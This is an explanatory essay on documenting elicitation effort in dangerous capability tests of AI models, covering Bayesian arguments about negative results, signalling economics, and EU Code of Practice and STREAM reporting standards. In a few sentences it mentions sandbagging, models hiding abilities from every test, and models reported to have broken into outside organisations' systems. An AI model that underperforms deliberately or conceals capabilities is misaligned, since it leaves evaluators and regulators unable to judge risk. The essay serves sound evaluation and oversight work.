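# Verifiable records of elicitation effort in dangerous capability testing

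## Why a negative test result needs a record of effort

A dangerous capability test checks whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping someone make a biological weapon. The models are mostly large language models, which read and write text and, with suitable software, can also run programs, search the web and work through a long task step by step. The developer is the company that built the model. The evaluator runs the test and may be a team inside the developer, a private outside body such as METR, or a government institute such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

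AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes several ways of testing. In automated tests, the model answers questions and another model grades the answers against an expert's rubric. In agent tests, the model uses a computer, often in a "capture the flag" format, where it must find an item hidden in a target system. In expert red teaming, specialists spend time trying to get dangerous help from the model. Uplift studies compare people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who have only existing tools, such as internet search.

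Large decisions depend on the results of dangerous capability tests. METR's example protocol for models that might do harm on their own lists four steps a developer could make conditional on a model's score, which are storing the model's weights (the file of numbers a thief would need to copy the model), using the model inside the company, releasing it, and building a stronger successor. Many developers have adopted similar safety frameworks, and rules in the EU and Illinois now call for outside evaluators or auditors, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). A negative result, which means that the evaluator did not find the dangerous capability or found it only below some threshold, often serves in practice as permission to go ahead.

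### Elicitation

What a model can do depends a good deal on how people use it. Elicitation is the work of bringing out what it can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls this "part science, part craft", and cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. The main forms are these:

- **Prompts:** the evaluator tells the model to split a problem into parts before attempting it.
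- **Tools:** the model gets a command line, so that it can run its code and see what happens.
- **Scaffolds:** software around the model keeps its notes, passes error messages back to it and lets it work in many steps.
- **More compute:** the evaluator lets the model read and write ten times as much text before stopping it.
- **Repeated attempts:** the model starts the same task ten times from scratch, and the evaluator keeps the best result.
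- **Several copies at once:** one copy of the model drafts a plan and another looks for the flaws in it.
- **Settings:** the evaluator varies the "temperature", which controls how predictable the model's output is.
- **Fine-tuning:** the evaluator trains the finished model further, for instance on solved problems of the same kind.
- **Getting past safeguards:** the evaluator uses a helpful-only version, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests.

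Under-elicitation is elicitation too weak to show a capability that the model has. METR's protocol offers a practical standard, under which a team has stopped too early if another team could rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance on the test tasks. But there is usually no other team, and nobody can tell from the score alone what one would have achieved.

### Why failure proves less than success

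If a model breaks into a test network, it has shown that it can, unless it cheated or the grading was wrong. How much work the evaluator put in hardly matters. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model scores zero whether it lacks the ability or would have got in with a better tool, a longer run or a different prompt.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats test results as lower bounds on capability. By the same paper's reasoning, evaluators could rule out misuse only if they were better than potential attackers at finding harmful uses for the model. This is hard for a team with a couple of weeks, since attackers can keep looking for as long as the model stays available. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out how the model was elicited is a claim about only one test configuration.

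A harmless set of tasks shows how large the difference can be. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave models the code and data behind published scientific papers and asked them to reproduce particular results. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 20 of 39 tasks in a scaffold called CORE-Agent. At the same reasoning setting, it solved 37 in another scaffold, Codex CLI. For each of the 19 tasks it failed in CORE-Agent, the model succeeded in at least one other scaffold.

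One task was to find which group of patients had the highest median value on a heart measurement. In CORE-Agent, the model missed a script because it didn't search one folder level deeper, and it took a wrong answer from an unrelated file. In Codex CLI, the model ran into a permissions problem, redirected the file paths, ran the original script and got the right answer.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in CORE-Agent, more than it solved in Anthropic's own Claude Code, so CORE-Agent is not simply a bad scaffold. An evaluator could reasonably have chosen it because of that result and still missed nearly half of what GPT-5.4 could do. If the tasks had been break-ins, the evaluator's report would have made GPT-5.4 seem much less dangerous than it was.

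A small compute budget can also produce a negative result. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed a particular practice network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens (word fragments), so a test with a smaller budget would have recorded failure for all of them.

Negative results can be useful evidence, but their value depends on the test procedure, which a score alone does not show. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far one result should shift a reader's belief. When the harmful behaviour is rare and the test is a fixed list of prompts, a negative result shifts it very little. But if the evaluator's procedure would usually elicit the behaviour from a dangerous model and seldom from a safe one, a few failed attempts are strong evidence of safety.

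### Why later events do not reveal the truth

An evaluator who wrongly reports that a model cannot help with a biological weapon will probably never learn of the mistake. Serious harm requires a person with the motive, materials and patience as well as the model, and such people are rare. If one appears, it may be years later, when many other models could also have helped.

Safeguards can also hide a dangerous capability after release. The model may refuse harmful requests, while filters block some outputs and the developer closes suspicious accounts. If nobody misuses the model, these safeguards may be the reason, and someone who steals the weights or gets around the refusals could still use the capability. A year without incidents therefore doesn't show whether a negative result came from a thorough test of a harmless model or a careless test of a dangerous one.

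If someone later draws out a capability that a test missed, the evaluator may not have been at fault. AISI's *Early lessons* points out that after a model's release, outsiders keep inventing agent frameworks and other methods that bring out new abilities. The successful method may not have existed at the time of the test.

A reviewer can sometimes accept a negative conclusion even when the developer's evidence for it is inadequate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined a risk report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. According to the review, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR judged this evidence inadequate and found, among other things, that Anthropic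 had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It still accepted the conclusion, because it had run its own tests since the model's release and there were no public reports of the model automating any key field.

The lack of any announcement was some evidence, because many honest people would like to automate research and some of them would surely have said so if they had succeeded. This reasoning does not apply to weapons, because few people try to build them and those who do have every reason to keep quiet. The case also shows that a developer can reach a correct conclusion from poor evidence, so a correct conclusion does not show that the work behind it was good.

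Outsiders can't directly check whether a model lacks a dangerous capability, so they have to judge how hard the evaluator tried to find it, which they can't see either. One team may have spent an afternoon on a model and another six weeks, and both can write that they "found no evidence" of the capability. An outsider can tell them apart only from an effort record, meaning the logs, settings, files and statements that show how hard the evaluator tried. A useful item in this record is called a signal, which is a fact that is more likely if the evaluator tried hard than if it did not. The size of that difference can be measured.

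### Who gains from weak effort

The developer has the most obvious reason to want a negative result. A positive result can delay a release or force the company to add costly safeguards, and often the company's own staff run the test. METR's protocol warns that developers who revise their tests after a model crosses a threshold may face "intense pressures" to design the new tests to give the desired result. Under-elicitation is an especially convenient way to get that result, because the team can stop a little early and still write a report in which every sentence is true.

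Outside evaluators have less to gain from a model's release, but they depend on the developer in other ways. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe the models risk losing access or facing legal threats. An evaluator that hopes to be invited to test the next model has a reason not to be too difficult about this one. Government institutes don't depend on developers' fees, but AISI also tests models before release by arrangement with the companies.

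The other tie is financial. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors' pay not depend on the result and that auditors disclose their financial links. It also notes that many experts in the field hold shares in the companies concerned. Disclosure helps readers know where to be suspicious, but it cannot show whether the evaluator searched properly.

A developer can also weaken an outside test by withholding information. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a finding in its own right, so that a developer cannot pass by telling them too little.

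Anyone short of time before a release will also be tempted to choose the quickest tests. AISI's *Early lessons* sets out three levels of testing: automated tests that take a few days, a standard level of one to two weeks with some manual work, and an intensive level that can take several weeks. AISI has low confidence that the quickest level shows the most a model can do.

### Innocent causes

A team with no motive to miss a capability may still run a weak search. Elicitation skill is scarce, and AISI finds that elicitation methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another, so a team that knew last year's model well may be less effective with a new one.

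Bugs are common too. METR's protocol mentions ambiguous tasks, faulty agent code and broken infrastructure, and includes reading the transcripts of failed runs (the full logs of what the model wrote, did and saw) to find out why they failed. In one run that Nadgir and colleagues examined, Claude Opus 4.6 found the fault in a program and computed the right value, but the run was recorded as a failure because the time limit expired before the model could submit its answer. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that in its cyber tests, the test software truncated about 7% of one model's Python outputs because they were too long to display, which may have lowered the model's score.

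Limited access has similar effects. Charnock and colleagues report that most outside evaluators have worked through an API, a remote connection for sending text to the model and receiving its replies. If the version available through the API refuses dangerous requests, the evaluator may end up measuring the model's refusals instead of its capabilities. Working on site does not always help. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into another company's systems, but they could not question the model involved.

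A model can cause a false negative by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. This can mislead even an honest and fairly capable team.

### The opposite error

Evaluators can also overstate a capability. If they tune their prompts and scaffold on the test tasks, the score partly reflects the tuning, which is why AISI keeps tuning tasks and test tasks separate. The score may also be too high because the model saw the answers in training or found a shortcut. In an earlier version of their benchmark, Nadgir and colleagues found 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as answers that a model could read from files already in the folder.

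A successful test result can mislead even when it is genuine. If the concern is a novice with a laptop, a success that took a team of specialists and a large budget does not show that the novice would succeed. Overstating the danger can delay releases and lead to expensive protection against risks that may not exist. A good record therefore has to let outsiders check successes as well as failures.

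### The facts to examine

An effort record has five core parts. The first is compute, or how much the model could read and write on each task before the evaluator stopped it. The second is the number of times the model started each task afresh, and the rule for turning those runs into a score. The third is the tools and scaffolds the model had to work with, including any changes the evaluator made to suit that model. The fourth is fine-tuning, which covers any further training and whether the evaluator had a version of the model without safeguards. The fifth is the time people spent on elicitation, and what they knew about the model and the danger they were testing for.

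## How to judge whether a recorded fact shows effort

An effort record can hold hundreds of facts, and most of them will look like evidence of effort. A fact is useful only if it changes the probability that the model has the dangerous capability after all. A calculation with invented numbers shows how large that change can be.

### What effort is worth

Suppose that before any test, an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has the capability. If the capability exists, a diligent evaluator finds it 90% of the time and one who makes little effort finds it 30% of the time. Neither ever reports a capability that isn't there.

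Suppose diligent evaluators test a thousand such models, 300 of which have the capability. They find it in 270 and miss it in 30, and they correctly report that the other 700 lack it. Of their 730 negative results, 30 are wrong, or about 4%. Perfunctory evaluators who test another thousand models find the capability in 90 and miss it in 210. Of their 910 negative results, 210 are wrong, or 23%.

In general, if *p* is the chance that the capability exists before the test and *d* is the chance that the test finds it, the chance that it exists despite a negative result is

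*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

A negative result from a perfunctory test lowers the outsider's estimate that the model has the dangerous capability from 30% to 23%, which hardly justifies running the test. But the outsider usually doesn't know which kind of evaluator wrote the report. If the two kinds are equally common, 240 of the 1,640 negative results are wrong, or 14.6%. A negative result is also weak evidence of poor work, since perfunctory evaluators produce 55% of them.

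### What a record is worth

Suppose next that 90% of diligent evaluators can produce a certain record, and that 60% of perfunctory ones can too. Among the negative results that come with the record, 657 are from diligent evaluators (27 of them wrong) and 546 are from perfunctory ones (126 wrong). In total, 153 out of 1,203 are wrong, so the outsider's estimate of the chance that a negative result is wrong falls only from 14.6% to 12.7%. If just 10% of perfunctory evaluators can produce the record, they contribute 91 negative results, 21 of them wrong, and the estimate falls to 6.4%.

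| What the outsider knows | Negative results | Wrong ones | Chance that the capability exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator was diligent | 730 | 30 | 4.1% |
| The evaluator was perfunctory | 910 | 210 | 23.1% |
| The evaluator could be either | 1,640 | 240 | 14.6% |
| Either, with a record that 60% of perfunctory evaluators can produce | 1,203 | 153 | 12.7% |
| Either, with a record that 10% of perfunctory evaluators can produce | 748 | 48 | 6.4% |

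Diligent evaluators produce both records equally often, so the difference in how strongly the records show effort comes entirely from how often perfunctory evaluators produce them. Someone judging a record should therefore spend more time on whether a perfunctory team could produce it than on whether a diligent team would.

A missing record is also evidence. If an evaluator fails to produce the easier record, the estimate rises from 14.6% to 19.9%, a larger change than producing it would have caused. No record can lower the estimate below 4.1%, because even a diligent evaluator sometimes misses the capability.

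Two of the assumptions are generous, and one of them is that there are no false alarms. As Kaur shows, false alarms make a negative result weaker evidence. If the diligent test also raised the alarm on 85% of harmless models, a negative result would leave a 22% chance of the capability, about the same as after a negative result from the perfunctory test.

The other assumption is that the model cooperates. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that a model can behave exactly like one that lacks an ability, so that tests of behaviour alone set no upper limit on what an uncooperative model can do. More elicitation effort does not fix this, though a more discerning evaluator may. If one capable model in ten could hide its ability from every test, the diligent evaluator's chance of detecting the ability in a capable model would drop from 90% to 81%, and the chance that a model has the ability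 despite a negative result would rise from 4.1% to 7.5%. Even a perfect record of effort would not show whether a model was hiding its ability.

### Holmström's principle: does the fact add information?

The economics paper *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) studies an employer who cannot see how hard a worker tries, only a result that depends partly on luck. One of its examples is a repairman whose care affects how long a machine runs before it breaks. If the machine also has a part that he doesn't look after, an early breakdown may not be his fault. An employer who can find out which part failed can write a better contract, with higher pay when the failed part was not one he looked after.

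This led Holmstrom to what economists now call the informativeness principle. An extra measure is worth using if, and only if, it carries information about effort beyond what the employer already has. In his notation *a* is effort, *x* the result and *y* the extra measure. The measure is worthless when the probability of seeing *x* and *y* together splits into two factors,

*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) · *h*(*x*, *a*),

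because effort then appears only in the factor that leaves *y* out. Otherwise the measure has some value, however noisy it is, provided that it costs nothing to collect and use. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes it as widely regarded as the most robust result in its field, with an influence on executive pay, insurance and regulation.

The same condition applies to each additional measure, given the measures already recorded. If an effort record lists the tokens used in every run, the total adds no information, but a note on why the evaluator stopped at that token budget might add a good deal.

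Holmstrom points out that his result shows only that a measure has some value, not how much. Both records in the table pass his test, although one is worth several times as much as the other. He also notes that an employer can save money by checking only after a bad result, or at random. Similarly, a reviewer could check the transcripts of a few runs, picked by the reviewer rather than the evaluator.

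A repair technician's employer has an advantage over the reader of a negative result. Better repair work tends to make the machine run longer, so the result is some evidence of effort, and the employer can reward it. In a capability test, the "good" result, a model that appears harmless, comes more often from lazy work, so nearly all the evidence of effort has to come from the record.

### Spence's condition: does the fact cost a weak evaluator more?

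Whether 60% or 10% of perfunctory evaluators can produce a record depends largely on what the record costs them. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) shows when costs separate good types from bad. In its model, employers can see applicants' education but not their productivity. One group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and the other is worth 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group ½, and it doesn't make anyone more productive.

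If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everyone else, a worker gains 1 by qualifying. Qualifying costs a less productive worker *y*\*, so he won't do it if *y*\* is more than 1. It costs a more productive worker half of *y*\*, so she will do it if *y*\* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though education teaches them nothing useful.

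If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it. A signal can therefore separate the groups only if it costs the weaker group more. The requirement must also be in the right range. In a market with equal numbers of both groups, everybody may meet a requirement of less than half a unit of education. Employers then learn nothing from it, but any applicant who skipped it would be worse off. Spence observes that such pointless job requirements can be stable.

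Effort records could easily become poor evidence if they report facts that any team can produce. A team that made little effort can report a large token count as easily as one that worked hard, since anyone can leave a model running in a loop overnight. Notes on failed transcripts are better evidence, because a team that has read its transcripts can hand over its notes with almost no extra work, while a team that hasn't must either do the reading now or invent notes that fit the logs.

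Whether a company would fake a record depends on the gain as well as the cost. Spence's weaker workers don't get the qualification because it would cost them more than the raise. If a company expects to earn millions from releasing its model a month earlier, having to spend $20,000 to fake a record will not deter it.

The employers in Spence's model also learn, some time after hiring, how productive each worker is, and they correct their beliefs about education. People who rely on negative test results rarely get such feedback. If they wrongly come to believe that 200 logged hours mean a thorough test, they may never find out.

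These ideas lead to four questions for any fact in an effort record.

### How closely does it track the chance of finding the capability?

Effort affects the calculation only through *d*, the chance that the test finds a capability that exists. A fact about effort is relevant if *d* would probably be lower if the fact were not true. A larger token budget can raise *d* up to a point. No model succeeded at the practice network attack described earlier with fewer than 30 million tokens, so raising the budget from 5 million to 50 million could make success possible, but raising it again might have no effect.

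Counts are especially likely to overstate the amount of independent evidence, even when the work was excellent. Kaur notes that an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has carried out one trial, not a hundred.

### What does faking it cost?

A reader applies Spence's condition by comparing how hard the fact is to produce for a team that did the work and for a team that did not. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, model someone who divides limited effort among several activities, which a judge sees only through scores. A scoring rule can bring about the effort the judge wants only if the person cannot score better by moving that effort into other activities.

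If a reviewer scores a record by tokens alone, an hour spent launching repeat runs that add millions of tokens will score higher than an hour spent reading transcripts, even if the reading turns up a broken tool. A sensible team under pressure will then stop reading transcripts.

Scoring several facts together can make effort harder to fake. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a restaurant that can pay for good reviews or for check-ins on a review site, but can raise both at once by serving better food. An evaluator who really improves a scaffold also tends to leave several traces, such as higher scores on practice tasks, fewer crashed runs and a dated series of code changes. Any one of these is easy to fake, but faking them all so that they agree takes more work, perhaps nearly as much as improving the scaffold.

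### Who else can confirm it?

Financial auditors have to rely partly on documents from the company they are checking. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the evidence standard for auditors of companies listed in the US, information from a knowledgeable outside source is more reliable than information from inside the company. It also treats originals as more reliable than copies, and evidence auditors obtain directly as more reliable than evidence they get through others. Asking the company's staff is not enough by itself to support a conclusion.

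A cloud provider's usage data is stronger evidence of effort than the evaluator's own spreadsheet, and raw transcripts are stronger evidence than a summary of them. The source has to be independent of whoever has an interest in the particular fact. A developer's server logs can confirm how many tokens an outside evaluator used, but they are weaker evidence when the developer's own team ran the test.

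The standard also warns that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. For example, ten signed statements in which the test team says it worked hard are not much better evidence than one.

### Does it keep its meaning once evaluators know they are judged by it?

A measure can stop working once people start to use it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for control. Frankel and Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019) explains one way this happens. People differ in what they would naturally do and in how good they are at gaming a measure. As the stakes rise, their behaviour reveals more about their skill at gaming and less about what they would have done anyway.

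In a second paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) consider what a decision-maker should do about this. In their example, a measure should get a weight of 1 when nobody is trying to game it. Once people respond to the weight, the data might justify only 0.7. But the decision-maker makes the most accurate decisions by committing to a still lower weight, say 0.6, because people then game the measure less and it becomes more informative. This commitment is hard to keep, since the improved data will seem to justify 0.75.

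A reviewer who announces that logged hours will count heavily can expect to learn less from them than one who gives them modest weight. According to Kleinberg and Raghavan, keeping the criteria secret is not a lasting solution, because people work out the rules from the decisions and insiders get an advantage.

Pressure to do well on a measure can also harm the work it leaves out. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that when a job has several parts, rewarding the one that is easy to measure draws attention away from the others. Factory workers paid by the piece may make more pieces but of lower quality. If quality is hard enough to measure, the employer may do better to pay a flat wage.

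A team that adopts a better scaffold only because reviewers will look for it is not gaming the measure, because the test still becomes more likely to find the capability. Gaming is possible when a team can improve the record without improving the test. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, separates the problem of closing this gap between measure and goal from the problem of stopping people from exploiting it. A designer of effort records has to work on both.

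### Inputs, choices and yields

Inputs are the resources the evaluator used, such as tokens, hours and runs. They are easy to count and outsiders can often confirm them, but they are also easy to pad. This makes them more useful for exposing a weak test than for proving a strong one. A very small total is strong evidence of a weak test, because nearly every diligent team will have used a fair amount, but a large total may show only that the evaluator had plenty of resources.

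Choices are the decisions that shaped the test, such as which scaffold to use, which prompts to drop and when to stop. A good choice may cost no more money than a bad one, but the team has to know enough to make it. GPT-5.4 reproduced 20 scientific results in one scaffold and 37 in another, so choosing the better scaffold probably helped more than many extra hours in the worse one would have. A record of choices is more convincing if it includes the options the team tried and rejected, with their scores. A careless team can copy a published set-up, but copying it may also improve the team's test.

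Yields are what the work produced. For example, a team might find that a tool was cutting off the model's output, fix it, and see the model solve three more practice tasks. Of the three, yields are usually the most closely related to the chance of finding the capability, and they are hard to produce without looking at what the model did.

Counts of repaired faults and reported improvements can mislead. Thirty repaired faults may reflect careful checking or a sloppy initial set-up, and a team that wants to show a large improvement can deliberately start with a poor scaffold. If a team reports no faults, either the set-up was sound or nobody checked. The record therefore has to include the starting point and the final state as well as the improvement, with transcripts that let someone else see the difference.

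### Skilled evaluators who need less effort

An expert who has elicited hacking skills from ten earlier models may achieve more in two days than a novice team does in two months, yet she would seem to have made little effort if judged by hours. It therefore seems wrong to make effort the target at all.

She may even leave out the usual evidence on purpose. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002), in *Too Cool for School?*, show that the best people sometimes skip the standard signals, while middling people use them to distinguish themselves from the worst. Skipping the signal then shows confidence, but only if there is some other source of information about quality, even a noisy one. Reputation is a poor source of that information in capability testing, because mistakes rarely come to light.

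The objection is a good one against counting hours, since a required minimum would frustrate experts who work quickly and favor evaluators who pad their hours. It does not affect the calculation, which defines a "diligent" evaluator as anyone with a 90% chance of finding the capability, whether through long work or know-how. In one of Kaur's examples, an evaluator succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A single campaign by this evaluator provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list, if each prompt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of drawing harm from a dangerous model and half that chance with a safe one.

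The expert can show her skill through her choices and yields. She can also try her method on a model known to have the capability and report how often it succeeds. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate. Skill can't replace every input, though. If the expert had stopped the practice network attack at 5 million tokens, she would probably have recorded the same failure as everyone else.

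## What rules and reporting standards ask for, and what developers disclose

Nobody has settled how much elicitation a dangerous capability test needs, but some rules and voluntary standards cover what an evaluator should record. The most detailed legal rules come from the European Union. A developer that follows the EU's Code of Practice has to tell a regulator how it elicited the model and what resources the testers had. It also has to give the regulator at least five random samples of the model's work from each relevant test, while the public usually sees much less than the regulator does.

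### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose misuse or loss of control could do large-scale harm. The Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties. Its final text, from July 2025, is reproduced on an unofficial website (Zacherl, *Code of Practice*, 2025). Signing is voluntary, and companies may demonstrate compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Under the Code's terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act.

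Appendix 3.2 of the Safety and Security chapter contains the rule on elicitation. Developers who sign must test their models with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", using techniques that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and sandbagging. The examples include fine-tuning the model and changing its prompts, tools, scaffolds and test-time compute.

"State of the art" is vague, but the appendix adds two minimum conditions. The elicitation must at least match what the relevant misuse actors could achieve, and it must match the model's expected use. For example, if a developer plans to build the model into a coding agent with a command line, the testers need an equivalent set-up.

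### Matching the people who might misuse the model

The work needed to meet the condition on misuse actors depends on who those actors are. Under the Code, the developer writes its own scenario for each systemic risk, and the scenario determines whose abilities the testers have to match. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a scenario, in which a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 tries to make a dangerous pathogen.

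Suppose this group could spend $5,000 on using the model. A test that stops every run after $20 of compute does not match what the group could do, however skilled the testers are. If the scenario involved a well-funded laboratory instead, even several weeks of fine-tuning by specialists might not be enough.

A developer that assumes weaker attackers can therefore meet the standard with less work. Reviewers need to see the scenario alongside the elicitation details, and should check whether it is realistic before checking whether the testers matched it. Appendix 3.2 sets no budget or timescale for misuse actors, but one of the Code's definitions describes hackers who might break into a company as having several months and up to €1 million for a single operation.

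The match can also go out of date as new methods appear, which the Code partly addresses. Developers must update their report to the regulator if better tools, more compute or further training have materially changed what the model can do, or if new evaluation methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate. For their most capable models, they must normally update the report at least every six months.

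### What testers must have, and what the regulator must see

Appendix 3.4 of the Code covers testers and their resources. The team has to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk being tested. The Code's indicators include a relevant PhD or three years of work in the field. Testers need adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. They also need enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods.

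The compute budget must allow for long runs, parallel runs and re-runs. Engineering support must cover the search for software bugs and refusals. Developers must normally appoint outside evaluators in addition to their own team, and these evaluators are entitled to the same kinds of support. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a related duty of a company's management to oversee whether the people responsible for risk get enough staff, money, information and compute.

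Measure 7.3 turns much of this into a reporting duty. The developer's Model Report, which goes to the EU's AI Office, has to contain:

- all test results that matter for understanding the risk, with the tasks and the scoring method
- a description of how the testers elicited the model
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks
- the access and other resources that internal and outside testers received

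Random samples are harder to manipulate than chosen examples, provided the developer really picks them at random. Outside evaluators may also send the details of their access and resources directly to the AI Office, so that the developer cannot edit them first.

A weakness of the duty to report resources is that it covers what testers were given, not what they used. A team with 20 days and a large compute budget might use only three days and a tenth of the budget. The description of the elicitation may reveal this, but only if it includes figures. A statement that the team had "adequate" compute repeats the wording of the rule and adds almost no information.

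Companies must send the AI Office the Model Report by the time the model reaches the market, redacted only where national security law requires it. The Office may allow a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days if it submits an interim report. Small companies may give less detail. The public gets only a summary, and only where one is necessary.

### Enforcement since August 2026

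The Commission could not enforce these rules during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55 of the Act, the legal basis for the Code's safety chapter, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

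The AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, said in October that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relies on reporting by Euronews, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies. None of these reported steps concerned weak elicitation, so it's still unclear how strictly the AI Office will interpret "state of the art".

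### STREAM, a standard for public reports

Most outsiders will never see a Model Report, so they have to rely on the report or "system card" that a developer publishes when it releases a model. STREAM, a voluntary standard for these published documents, covers sets of test questions or tasks about chemical and biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues drew it up after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and they think many of its criteria would suit other dangers too.

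On each of the 28 criteria, a public report earns half a point if it contains the "minimum" and a full point if it also contains the details for "full credit". Three of the criteria deal with elicitation.

Under the first, a report must identify which versions of the model the evaluator tested. At minimum, it must disclose whether any of them was identical to the released version and whether its safeguards were complete, reduced or minimal. If none was identical, full credit also requires an estimate of how their abilities differ from the released version's.

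The second criterion covers safeguards. At minimum, the report must list the safeguards active in each test and disclose whether the evaluator tried to bypass them or used a modified model instead. For full credit, it must describe how rigorous those attempts were, such as by giving the time spent, or explain why the evaluator made none. It should also disclose how much refusals affected the results.

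The third criterion covers the elicitation methods. The minimum is a list of the methods, including the prompts, tools, scaffolds, fine-tuning and any rule for choosing among several answers. Full credit also requires a detailed description of each method, the data used for fine-tuning, how the team designed its prompts, the limits on tokens or running time, and settings such as temperature.

The Code and STREAM therefore produce different records, as a comparison across the five core parts of an effort record shows.

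| Part of the record | EU Code: what the AI Office receives | STREAM: what a public report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The compute provided to the testers | The limit on tokens or running time |
| Repeated runs | The scoring method and random samples | The number of runs and the uncertainty of the score |
| Tools and scaffolds | A description of the elicitation | A detailed description, with prompts where possible |
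| Fine-tuning and safeguards | The testers' access to the model | Fine-tuning data, active safeguards and attempts to get past them |
| Time and skill | The time and staff provided to the testers | No general requirement, only the rigour of attempts to get past safeguards |

STREAM's biggest gap is in the last row. Its example answer for the third criterion mentions six researchers who worked on elicitation for eight weeks, but a report can earn full credit without giving figures like these.

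The standard also measures only the quality of the reporting. An evaluator that used one plain prompt, no tools and a limit of 2,000 tokens could earn full credit for elicitation methods by describing all of this precisely. A high score is therefore poor evidence of effort, but the detail it requires lets readers see when a test was weak.

### What developers have disclosed

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time. For most of the tests, two of them graded the report separately, and then all three settled the disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

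None of the reports gave full details of elicitation. The best-documented test in each report met, at least in part, 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude and 5 of 19 for Gemini. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so the grades reflect what they disclosed without the checklist, not how well they follow it.

In one of the examples, OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model had to pick one answer. When the test's makers used a harder version, in which the model had to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, but a reader could easily have concluded from its scores that the new model was no better at virology.

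In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, compared the disclosures of eight developers with Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code. For five of them (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) it entered "Not Mentioned". A reader would have no grounds for trusting a negative result from these five companies, though they may have done elicitation without disclosing it.

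The other three developers disclosed different things. Anthropic reported flexible token limits in cyber tests, prompts revised after a study of failures, and helpful-only model versions in weapons tests. Google DeepMind gave numbers for some tests, such as 10 to 50 attempts at cyber tasks. For machine-learning research, it compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours. OpenAI reported the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts at hacking challenges. It also mentioned special training, scaffolds and prompts "where relevant", but did not specify which tests they applied to, which a reader needs to know to judge a negative result.

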